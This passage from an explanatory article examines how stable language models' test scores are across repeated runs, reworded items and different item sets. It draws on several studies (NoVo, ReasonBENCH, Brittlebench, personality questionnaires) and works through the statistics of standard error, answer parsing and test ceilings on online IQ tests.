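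This seems to contradict the formula, but the model worked inside three elaborate procedures instead of simply answering questions. One procedure alternates between reasoning and looking things up, while the other two explore many partial solutions and keep the promising ones. Each procedure calls the model many times, so one different word early on can change everything that follows, and some procedures also include random steps. The tasks were number puzzles, university science problems and sonnets. In two of the nine combinations of procedure and task, every run had the same score, so those two provide no information about the effect of temperature.

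The result is good evidence that temperature 0 doesn't make a complicated system repeatable, but weak evidence about one-word answers to vocabulary items. Those answers have far fewer chances for a near-tie, so the formula's prediction should hold much better for them.

Researchers can't always choose the temperature. Potatmitis and colleagues could give their twelve models matching settings only where the companies' interfaces allowed it. They tested temperature on a model that doesn't reason at length before answering. For three reasoning models, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, they instead varied the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Over ten runs at each level, more effort reliably produced more text and higher costs, but did not reliably raise the score or reduce the spread.

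### A vocabulary test given three times

In *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, Klein and Kovacs (2024) gave NoVo, a vocabulary test with human norms, three times each to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the study clearly shows that a score can stay the same even when the individual answers change.

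Each NoVo item lists nine words, and the test-taker must pick the two closest in meaning. One item listed "begin", "believe", "add", "buy", "stop", "start", "design", "read" and "spend". The test is *adaptive*, meaning that after each answer a program re-estimates the test-taker's ability and picks a next item whose difficulty roughly matches it. An item's difficulty, estimated from people's answers, is the ability level at which a person has a 50% chance of solving it. The program's final estimate is the ability level that makes the pattern of all the right and wrong answers most likely.

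Each session had 20 items, and one of the researchers typed the chatbot's answers into the program. The researchers left the temperature at its default because they wanted to test what an ordinary user gets. They varied how much randomness the program used in choosing items, so the three sessions had different but overlapping sets. Across the three sessions, ChatGPT received 35 of the 60 items in the pool and Bing received 41.

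The program reports ability in standard deviations above or below the norm sample's average. The last column below gives the same results on the IQ scale.

| | Session | Ability | Percentile | IQ equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | First | 1.52 | 94 | 123 |
| ChatGPT | Second | 1.60 | 95 | 124 |
| ChatGPT | Third | 1.70 | 96 | 126 |
| Bing | First | 1.40 | 92 | 121 |
| Bing | Second | 1.60 | 95 | 124 |
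| Bing | Third | 1.71 | 96 | 126 |

All six estimates are above 1.23, the average for native English speakers with a doctorate. Klein and Kovacs note that a person with such results would probably count as gifted. But the IQ equivalents are inflated, because the norm sample of 9,093 people was not representative and included many non-native speakers. Native speakers who had finished high school averaged 0.59, so the models would have ranked lower among native speakers alone.

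ChatGPT was given 16 items more than once, and Bing 17. Each gave conflicting answers on seven, for a total of 14 out of 33 (42%). In one odd failure, the chatbot answered "large and big" to an item whose nine words included "large", "final" and "last" but not "big". In many cases, an invented answer like this came after a correct answer to the same item in an earlier session, so the model had not failed for lack of knowledge.

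The 42% would probably be lower on an ordinary test. An adaptive test avoids items that are very easy or very hard for the test-taker, and a model would be most likely to give the same answer again on those items.

### How a total can hold steady while the answers change

When a model takes a test twice, points lost on some items cancel points gained on others in the total. If the model solves an item with probability p, the two runs conflict on that item with probability 2p(1 − p). Summing this over all items gives the expected number of conflicts. If the items vary independently, the sum is also the variance of the difference between the two totals. So if two runs conflict on D items, their totals typically differ by about √D items.

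| Items in the test | Conflicts at a rate of 42% | Typical difference between two totals | As a share of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8 | 3 items | 14% |
| 100 | 42 | 6.5 items | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 420 | 20 items | 2% |

On a long test, a model can change its answers to hundreds of questions while its total score moves by only a couple of percentage points.

NoVo had only 20 items per session, so the rule suggests that its totals should have been fairly unsteady. An adaptive test doesn't report a simple total, so an exact comparison is impossible, but the agreement between the six estimates may be partly luck. The standard deviation of Bing's three IQ equivalents is 2.4 points. With only three values, the real standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points. Klein and Kovacs are right that the differences they saw were small, but three sessions are too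 few to show that they usually would be.

The rule also fails if something affects a whole run at once. A model that misreads the instructions or refuses a type of question may lose points on many items, and these losses don't cancel out. This is more likely when a researcher gives all the items in one conversation, where an early misunderstanding carries over to later items.

### Whether the noise belongs to the performance

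Given the conflicting answers, Klein and Kovacs doubt that reliability still has its normal meaning if a machine's "true performance itself contains a substantial amount of noise". They say human scores vary mainly between people, and each person performs consistently.

This is not a problem for the arithmetic, because the true score is defined as an average. It isn't noisy even when every answer is, as with the coin-tossing model discussed earlier.

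But inconsistent answers do affect what the score means. We naturally take a person's vocabulary score to mean that they know certain words and not others. ChatGPT's score can't be read that way if it gets the same word right in one session and wrong in the next. The ability estimate doesn't show this inconsistency, so a report of the score should include the share of repeated items on which the answers agreed.

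The contrast with people is partly an assumption, because Klein and Kovacs didn't give any people the same items twice. The survey described earlier found that people do change some of their answers to opinion questions. A retest could show fairly cheaply how often they do so on NoVo, and whether the rate is anywhere near 42%.

### Two larger studies of repeated answers

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis and colleagues repeated their tests far more often, running 12 models 30 times each on six tasks. These included computer programming, questions that combine facts from several documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tasks are mostly cognitive, but they are benchmarks for machines and have no human norms.

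The researchers then broke down the variance in the scores on individual questions. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6% of it when they compared models, and 1.2% when they compared procedures for using one model. This component measures only whether one run as a whole went better than another, so it misses changes in individual answers that cancel out. For example, a model that gets the fifth question right and the ninth wrong in one run, and the reverse in the next, adds nothing to it. Such flips are included in the variance that the analysis could not explain, which was 26.7% for models and 24.8% for procedures. These figures are upper limits on the flips, because the unexplained variance may also include other things. The results fit the arithmetic above, in which total scores are much steadier than individual answers.

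Even so, a single run could mislead. On the questions that combine several documents, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on average than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but it won only 88% of the comparisons between single runs of the two models. More runs narrowed the 95% confidence interval for a model's average, which was typically about 5 percentage points wide with three runs, 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with thirty. In each of three pairs of models from the same family, the larger model was steadier.

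Niu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking on about 3,900 questions from ten years of the Chinese qualifying examination for medical laboratory staff. The examination is a cognitive test, mostly of professional knowledge, with a pass mark of 60% instead of norms. The researchers divided the questions into four papers, and each model took each paper three times, at least 24 hours apart. Each sitting was in a new conversation, with web search and ChatGPT's memory feature off.

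The total scores were very stable. Both models got between 86% and 94% of the questions right on every paper, and the largest gap between two sittings of one paper was 1.6 percentage points. The individual answers were fairly stable. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Judging by the published test statistics, the researchers computed kappa from whether each answer was right or wrong. If so, any two sittings conflicted on only about 3% to 6% of the questions, compared with 42% of the repeated items in Klein and Kovacs's study.

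With roughly 970 questions per paper, that is 25 to 57 conflicts. By the square-root rule, two totals should then typically differ by five to eight questions. The largest gap was 15 questions, which is not surprising across 24 comparisons.

Part of the improvement over 2024 may come from better models, but the tests were also very different. Most of the examination questions were easy for these models, whereas NoVo's program looked for items near the limit of the test-taker's ability. The examination questions were also old and publicly available, and a model that memorised an answer during training will repeat it reliably. When Niu and colleagues sorted the mistakes, the largest group was questions that a model got wrong in all three sittings. On these questions the models behaved as if they had fixed gaps in their knowledge, so asking again would not have helped.

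### Personality questionnaires and a comparison with people

Some of the most extensive repeat testing has used personality and attitude questionnaires. Although these don't measure ability, they show how much more stable total scores are than answers to individual questions.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models at a temperature of 1, with each item in a separate request. Three of the items happened to appear twice within the same questionnaire, with identical prompts. The models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of the usable pairs, and the correlation between the first and second answers was 0.55. This consistency is poor by the standards of human tests, though three items are a small sample.

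Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same answer scale. The researchers averaged each model's answers to these items separately for the two appearances, and the averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50 models. Random errors largely cancel in an average of 35 answers, which has about a sixth of the standard error of a single answer. The wide range of models also raises the correlation, as it would any reliability coefficient. However, the repeated items came with different questionnaires' instructions, which makes the correlation more impressive.

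Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models directly with people in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*. Four models, including GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1-8B, each completed a set of personality questionnaires 100 times. Sixty people completed the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and their retest correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. The researchers concluded that the models were much less stable than the people.

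Their numbers don't support this conclusion, because they report correlations for the people, which reflect only relative standing, and variances for the models, which reflect changes in score. A fair comparison would use standard errors in score points for both.

On the study's Big Five questionnaire, each trait score runs from 12 to 60. Across GPT-4o's 100 runs, its scores had standard deviations of 1.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the trait, while Llama's were 2.9 to 3.4. The people's retest correlations were 0.76 to 0.90. If their trait scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of measurement, which estimates how much one person's score varies between tests, would be 2.5 to 3.9 points. GPT-4o would then have been steadier than the average person, and Llama about as steady. The 8 points is an assumption, but people's scores would have to be much less spread out for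 the researchers' conclusion to hold.

The study also says that the variance for an individual person "approached zero", which can't be right if the retest correlation for one trait was only 0.76. The two-week gap between the human tests puts the people at a disadvantage, since the models had no such gap. The researchers also report fixing the models' random seeds, which should have suppressed much of the variation between runs, so GPT-4o's scores might vary more in ordinary use than these figures suggest. They don't explain why the scores still varied with fixed seeds.

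## Rewording the same question

Rerunning a test with the same prompts shows how much a score varies by chance, but not how much it depends on the wording of the questions. For example, "How are a kite and an airplane alike?" could just as well be worded "In what way are a kite and an airplane similar?" To find out whether such a change affects the score, researchers give a model several wordings of each item and compare the answers. Their results depend heavily on which changes they count as mere rewording.

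### When two wordings are the same item

A new version of an item is a true wording variant only if it has the same right answer as the original, requires the same skills and is equally hard for people. A researcher can check whether the two versions are equally hard by giving both to people.

The conditions rule out different kinds of changes to a question. "What can both a kite and an airplane do?" has the same answer as the original but is easier, because it reveals that the answer is an activity. Replacing a written description of a puzzle with a picture keeps the answer the same but requires different skills.

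| Change | Same answer? | Same skills? | Same difficulty for people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Alike" becomes "similar" | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| The answer options appear in reverse order | Yes, under another letter | Yes | Usually |
| An English item becomes a Chinese one | Usually | Mostly for arithmetic, often not for vocabulary | Only a trial with people can tell |
| A detail in a story changes what a character knows | Often not | No | Often not |

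Reversing the order of the answer options keeps the question the same except in special cases, such as an item whose last option is "none of the above". The order can still change a model's score, because some models tend to pick the option in a particular position. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly in any order and picks option A on the other 40. If A is right on 10 of those, the model scores 70. If another order makes A right on 20 of them, it scores 80.

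Translation is riskier. The NoVo vocabulary item that pairs "begin" with "start" has no exact Chinese equivalent, so a translator has to choose new words whose difficulty nobody has measured. Even a simple answer scale can be mistranslated. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google Translate turned "a little agree" into Korean for "hardly agree". The researchers caught this mistake, but they checked only a sample of their translations.

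### Why an altered story tests validity

Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test children's *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a well-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved.

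Renaming the girls in the Sally-Anne test produces a wording variant, but making the basket and the box out of glass changes the question, because Sally can now see the marble in the box when she returns. Having the same answer isn't enough to make two versions the same item. If Anne never touches the marble, the right answer is still the basket, but the child only needs to remember where the marble is and no longer has to consider a false belief.

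Suppose a model answers "the basket" to all three versions, every time. It scores 100% on the original, 0% on the glass version and 100% on the third, and each score is perfectly reliable. A researcher who treated the stories as wording variants would report an average of 67% and a large wording error, even though the measurement is precise. Given this pattern, the model's right answer to the original probably didn't come from working out what Sally knows. This is a matter of validity because it concerns what the score means.

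A model may fail the glass version because it overlooked one word, as people sometimes do, so the researcher needs people's scores on both versions too. A researcher who wants to measure reasoning about beliefs in general could also include glass containers in the test. The stories would then be different items of one test, and the differences between the scores on them would show how much the overall score depends on the choice of items.

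### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

For questions with right and wrong answers, the most detailed evidence here comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They took six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, and altered the prompts in fifteen ways:

- Six alterations changed the words or spacing, for example with typos, missing short words, or words split in two.
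- Three added padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Three added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Three were paraphrases by GPT-4o, with different vocabulary, different sentence structure or no restrictions.

The study covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer their companies' best models. For five of the eight models, the table gives the original score, averaged over the benchmarks, and the largest loss from any alteration in each group.

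| Model | Original score | Words and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | None |

Romanou and colleagues counted an alteration as harmless if the right answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to find it. To check the riskiest alterations, they had a language model judge 2,400 altered questions. It found five failures, and its judgements agreed with those of human experts 94% of the time. The failures included questions in which the alteration had split a phrase like "greater than".

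This check tests whether the answer stays the same, but not whether the question stays equally hard for people. The typo program had a 50% chance of altering each word, and a person would surely find the resulting test harder, so its effect on a model's score is partly due to the added difficulty. Padding and paraphrases fit the definition above much better. The paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, and raised those of the two Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have put the questions into more standard language, which would make them easier.

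GPT-5 is the exception, but its losses are oddly similar. The padding barely affected its score, while ten of the other twelve alterations each lowered it by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered it almost as much as a complete paraphrase. Given that similarity, a common cause seems at least as likely as real sensitivity to wording. For example, the original questions might have been run under slightly different conditions. The loss from paraphrasing is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

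### How much of the variance comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also calculated what share of a model's right and wrong answers varies with the wording. Let p be the share of an item's versions that the model gets right. Across all items and versions,

total variance = variance of p across items + average of p × (1 − p).

The first term is large when the model gets some items right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second is large when it gets the same item right in some versions and wrong in others. The share due to wording is the second term divided by the total.

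Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right in every version, 20 wrong in every version, and the remaining 20 right in half of their versions. Its average score is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the last 20 items vary with wording, and they contribute 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 to that total. The share due to wording is therefore 0.05/0.21, or about 24%.

In the study, this share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The share doesn't measure how far a total score moves. If the 20 unstable items in the example vary independently, the total score has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points between versions. The total moves much more when one alteration shifts many items in the same direction, as the quotation marks did with Llama 3.1 8B. The share also depends on the list of alterations, since adding more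 destructive ones would increase it.

Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their formula can't separate the effect of wording from noise between runs. The coin-tossing model discussed earlier would get each item right in about half of its versions, and the formula would attribute nearly all of its variance to wording, although wording has no effect on the model's answers. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their wording component as an upper bound. They assume that the noise is small because the software picked words almost deterministically, but even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output, so only a second run of each version could confirm this assumption.

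The same caution applies to their finding that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of those changes would probably have occurred on a rerun with no alteration. Many were also small. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models lowers the correlation between the old and new rankings from 1 to 0.94, and the average correlation for the mildest alteration was 0.91. Quotation marks and line breaks had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

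### Two early questionnaire studies that seem to disagree

Huang and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire, to GPT-3.5 Turbo and three other models. They combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two option orders, giving 2,500 settings per model. Testing every combination can reveal problems that appear only when several changes occur together. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 77 settings gave clearly deviant results, and nearly all of these were in Chinese or Arabic with the options numbered in descending order of agreement.

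Apart from these, the model's scores were fairly steady. Across all settings, each trait score had a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is more consistent than people. But the human figures measure how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's score varies when the questions change.

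The two figures give a rough estimate of reliability for a hypothetical group of test-takers who differ as much as people do but have the model's errors. With an error of 0.3 and a spread of 0.7, the reliability is 1 − 0.3²/0.7², or 0.82. Across the five traits it is between 0.75 and 0.82. That is about as good as people's retest reliability over eight weeks on the newer version of this questionnaire, even though the model's errors include variation across ten languages. The coefficient would be lower in an actual group of models, because their answers tend to be more alike than people's.

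Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*. They asked 17 models to answer yes or no to 693 statements from 39 questionnaires. When they swapped the order of the two options, most of the models they could test for consistency gave the same answer more than 70% of the time. The models did much worse with negation. When the researchers reversed a statement's meaning, 10 of 15 models reversed their answer, as a consistent model would, only about half the time or less.

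Negating a statement should change the answer, so a negated statement is not a wording variant by the definition above. Like the glass box, it tests whether the answer depends on the statement's meaning. A model that says yes to everything would score 100% for consistency when the order of the options changes and 0% when the statement is negated.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Shu and colleagues counted changes in single answers, while Huang and colleagues looked at averages of eight to ten answers, in which many changes cancel out. The studies also tested different models. Most of Shu and colleagues' models were small even for 2023, and only three, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, passed all of their consistency checks.

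### Newer questionnaire studies

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, with five runs each. They rephrased every item, reversed the order of the options, or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. Unusually, they also gave the reworded items to people. The table shows how many answers stayed the same for four of the models on the eight-item racism questionnaire.

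| Model | Item rephrased | Options reversed | Colon replaced by question mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 28% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 70% | 64% |

Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, would produce this pattern of 0% and 100% if it always picked the same number, whatever that number stood for. Its answers would look perfectly stable when the test was rerun or the punctuation changed, and only reversing the options would expose the problem.

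With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, replacing a colon changed slightly more answers than rephrasing the whole item did. The colon seems unlikely to matter that much. The models ran at their default temperatures, so it's more likely that about a third of Gemini's answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Testing the same prompt twice would show how much of the instability comes from wording.

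The 144 people who answered both the original and the rephrased items also changed many of their answers. Most models' consistency was within or above the normal range for people, but on the racism questionnaire, four of the smaller or more specialised models fell below this range in at least one run. People answered both versions in one sitting, so some may have remembered their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

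Tosato, Helbling and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper for AAAI's 2026 AI conference. They gave models two personality questionnaires in 250 question orders and with 100 paraphrases of each question. Each questionnaire ran as one conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of over 0.3 on a five-point scale.

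Most of this spread came from the order of the questions. Paraphrasing made the spread significantly larger in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in 19 smaller ones. Perhaps the smaller models' answers already varied so much with question order that the paraphrases made no visible difference. Large models also became more consistent when they could see their earlier answers, while small ones became much less consistent.

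The paper's title makes a standard deviation of 0.3 for one answer sound more dramatic than it is. A trait score that averages nine answers has a standard deviation of only 0.1 if their errors are independent. Errors from question order may not be independent, since one early answer can influence several later ones, but the trait score should still vary less than the single answers.

Changing the language has a larger effect. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compared nine models on seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. In Chinese, scores tended to be higher for loyalty and respect for authority and lower for fairness and agreeableness. The models also left different questions unanswered in each language, after up to five attempts. Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 34% of the items in English but only 6% in Chinese. Each score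 was the average of the valid answers, so Kimi-K2's English and Chinese scores often came from different sets of items.

The researchers also compared two wordings of the instructions, but they used the first in April 2026 and the second ten weeks later, in late June. They note that companies may have changed their models in between. Some models' scores shifted noticeably, while those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini changed little, but the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of any changes to the models.

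### When the answer is right but the software can't read it

In most of these studies, a program searches the model's text for an answer. A strict program that looks for "B" marks the answer wrong if the model writes out the correct option in words. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of marking causes much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt layouts, and found that strict matching often missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. They also criticise a method that ignores the model's text and compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.

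Shu and colleagues accepted only the first token as an answer, and adding one space after "Answer:" reduced Falcon-7B's share of valid answers from 100% to zero. A space can't have removed the model's opinions, so the failure was in the format of its answers. To compare valid answers, the researchers also used probabilities, the method that Hua and colleagues distrust.

Some of the largest losses in Romanou and colleagues' study seem to have the same cause. Their software counted an answer only if its letter appeared between two special markers. When the prompts included worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below the roughly 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. A model that was merely confused would guess and score near that level. Most likely, the software couldn't find a letter in many of the model's answers and marked them wrong.

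In the main results, typos, missing short words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.1 points on average. In a separate analysis that left out questions with unreadable answers, the same three changes lowered its score by 2.8 points when it answered without reasoning first. The two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may explain only part of the difference.

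Misread answers don't explain everything, though. Jung and colleagues checked 100 outputs from each model by hand and found that their program had read at least 98% of them correctly. Reversing the options still changed most of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on all three questionnaires, so the model had really chosen differently.

A more flexible marker, such as another language model that judges whether an answer is right, would solve part of the problem but is also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested such judges with reworded instructions and found no wording that was best across all datasets. Instructions that were closer in meaning did not produce more consistent scores. Overall results could be similar even when the judges disagreed about individual answers.

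Whether an unreadable answer should count as wrong depends on what the score is for. A company that feeds a model's answers into other software has good reason to count it as a failure. In a vocabulary test, though, an unreadable answer is weak evidence of whether the model knows the word, and an examiner who couldn't read a person's handwriting would ask what they had written. Reporting the share of unreadable answers separately serves both purposes.

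### What carries over to cognitive tests

The questionnaire figures don't transfer directly to tests with right and wrong answers. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change on a questionnaire, but a new answer on an ability test affects the score only if it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. A model that has learned an answer well should also give it a high probability under any reasonable wording, whereas nothing comparable favours one answer about the model's own personality. As with repeated runs, the items most sensitive to wording should be those near the limit of the model's ability.

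Reasoning before answering may also affect results differently on the two kinds of test. Tosato and colleagues found that it usually made questionnaire answers more variable. In Romanou and colleagues' analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, it raised the score and slightly reduced the loss from altered prompts, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

These studies suggest that carefully paraphrasing questions with right answers changes most capable models' scores by about a point, and some models' scores by perhaps 5 points. These are averages over long benchmarks, where the effects on different items largely cancel out. They would cancel out less on Similarities, which has only 18 items. If a model answers 6 of the 30 items on a test correctly in only half of their wordings, choosing a new wording for each item gives its total score a standard deviation of 1.2 items, or 4% of the test.

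The wording of the instructions may matter more than the wording of individual items, because it affects every item at once. Leaving out the word "Listen", which caused problems for some models in the WAIS-IV study, might have saved them points on many items of the same subtest. None of the studies in this section reworded the WAIS-IV, NoVo or any other cognitive test with human norms, so nobody can yet say how many IQ points a model's score varies with wording.

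Researchers could measure the effect of rewording with few resources. They would write several versions of the instructions and items in advance, check with people that the versions are equally hard, vary the order of any answer options, and run each version at least twice. They would then report the average score over all versions, because reporting only the best version's score would give the model the same unfair advantage as reporting its best run.

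## A different set of questions: test length, ceilings and the IQ scale

A reworded item is still the same item, but replacing it with a new item of the same kind brings in another source of error. A test contains only a small sample of the questions that it could have included, and a model may happen to be unusually good or bad at those in the sample. Rerunning the test can't reveal this because every run has the same questions.

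The most widely reported IQ scores for language models come from Tracking AI, a website run by the television producer Maxim Lott. One of its two tests is the online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. It has 35 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 25 of them.

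### Twenty-five right out of 35

Suppose there is an endless supply of such puzzles, o1 can solve a share p of them, and the test is a random draw of n. The number it solves then varies from one possible test to another, with

standard error = √(n × p × (1 − p)).

The best estimate of p is 25/35, or 0.71, so the standard error is √(35 × 0.71 × 0.29), or about 2.7 puzzles. Two standard errors in each direction span about 20 to 30 right answers. The formula is the same as for the coin-tossing model, but here p is the share of puzzles the model can solve, and the formula applies even to a model that never changes an answer.

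Averaging seven runs would reduce the standard error to 2.7/√7, or 1.0, if o1 had a 71% chance of solving each puzzle. It would leave the standard error at 2.7 if o1 always solved the same 25 puzzles, and real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

A longer test helps in both cases, but slowly, because halving the error as a share of the test takes four times as many items. For a model that can solve 71% of the pool:

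| Items in the test | Standard error in items | As a share of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 (the length of Similarities) | 1.9 | 10.6% |
| 35 (Mensa Norway) | 2.7 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| 300 | 7.8 | 2.6% |

The figure of 2.7 is probably somewhat too high for an IQ test, because test designers include easy, medium and hard items in planned numbers rather than drawing items at random. Suppose every version of the test had 15 easy puzzles, all of which o1 can solve, 15 medium ones, of which it can solve 60%, and 5 hard ones, of which it can solve 20%. o1 would still average 25, but the standard error would be 2.1.

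Norms also remove some of the error. If one set of puzzles is harder than another, people do worse on it too, so its norm table gives a higher IQ for the same number of right answers. The table can't correct for puzzles that are hard for the model but not for people, or the reverse.

All of this concerns matrix puzzles, and a model's standing in them may differ a lot from its standing in other parts of an intelligence test. In June 2026 PsyPost reported that researchers had given language models a 1996 IQ test with 14 categories of questions and found widely different results on the verbal, numerical and visual ones. Adding more matrix puzzles would make only the matrix puzzle score more precise.

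### What one more right answer is worth

To turn right answers into an IQ, a test publisher can find the share of the norm sample that did at least as well and then look up the IQ that the same share of a bell curve exceeds. Part of the table for a hypothetical 35-item test, with norms from 1,000 people, might look like this:

| Right answers | People with at least this many | IQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
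| 20 | 500 | 100 |
| 21 | 440 | 102 |
| 33 | 23 | 130 |
| 34 | 8 | 136 |
| 35 | 1 | 146 |

A person who goes from 20 right answers to 21 overtakes 60 people but gains only 2 IQ points, because so many people have an IQ near 100. A person who goes from 34 to 35 overtakes seven people and gains 10 points. Near the top of such a test, a single lucky guess or misread puzzle can change someone's IQ score by more than half a standard deviation.

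The real test seems to have a more even scale. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (March 2024), Lott reported that GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers over two runs, for an IQ of 85, and found that each question in that range was worth 3 points. The highest possible score is 151, presumably for 35 right answers. That is 66 IQ points above GPT-4's score for 22 more right answers, again an average of exactly 3 points each. If the last few questions are worth more than 3 points, some in the middle must be worth less.

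A straight line through these two results gives a rough conversion:

IQ ≈ 46 + 3 × right answers.

For o1's 25 right answers, this gives an IQ of about 121. The standard error of 2.7 puzzles becomes 8 IQ points, so two standard errors either side gives a range of 105 to 137, or from the 63rd percentile to the 99th. Even with the smaller error of 2.1 puzzles, the range is 108 to 134. A news story that gives only the score of 121 doesn't tell readers how imprecise it is.

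The conversion is also unreliable for low scores. Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85, so Lott extended the 3-point rule downwards, and he points out that random guessing would earn 63.5. That figure is consistent with six options per puzzle, since a guesser would then get 35/6, or about 5.8, right on average. An "IQ" in the low sixties on this scale is therefore at chance level, and doesn't mean that a model reasons like a person with an IQ of 63.

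### Scores at the ceiling

A test's *ceiling* is the top of its range, where it can no longer tell strong test-takers apart. Language models reached some ceilings early. In 2023, a psychologist reported in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* that ChatGPT got the maximum score on two subtests of an older edition of the WAIS. In the 2024 WAIS-IV study, GPT-4o scored 19 on the Information subtest, also the maximum.

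The binomial formula is misleading at the ceiling. With 35 right answers out of 35, the best estimate of p is 1 and the standard error is zero. But a model that can solve only 92% of such puzzles still has about a 5% chance of solving all 35 (0.92 multiplied by itself 35 times). On the straight-line conversion, 92% corresponds to an IQ of about 143, so a model with a perfect 151 could have an ability some way below that score, or any ability above it. If its ability is above the ceiling, repeating the test would just produce more scores of 151.

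Leading models have now reached the top of both tests on Lott's website. In April 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported that the OpenAI model scored 150, one point below the public test's maximum. If that score is an average of seven runs and each question is worth 3 points, the model made two or three mistakes in 245 answers. In September 2026, the Chinese news portal 网易 (NetEase) reported a perfect 151 in *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压*.

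The website's other test, whose questions Lott has not published, has a lower ceiling of 136. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reports the results for July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 136, and Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable came next with 130. Because both OpenAI models reached the ceiling, they may be equally good at these puzzles or one may be much better, and their 6-point lead over Claude could understate the real difference.

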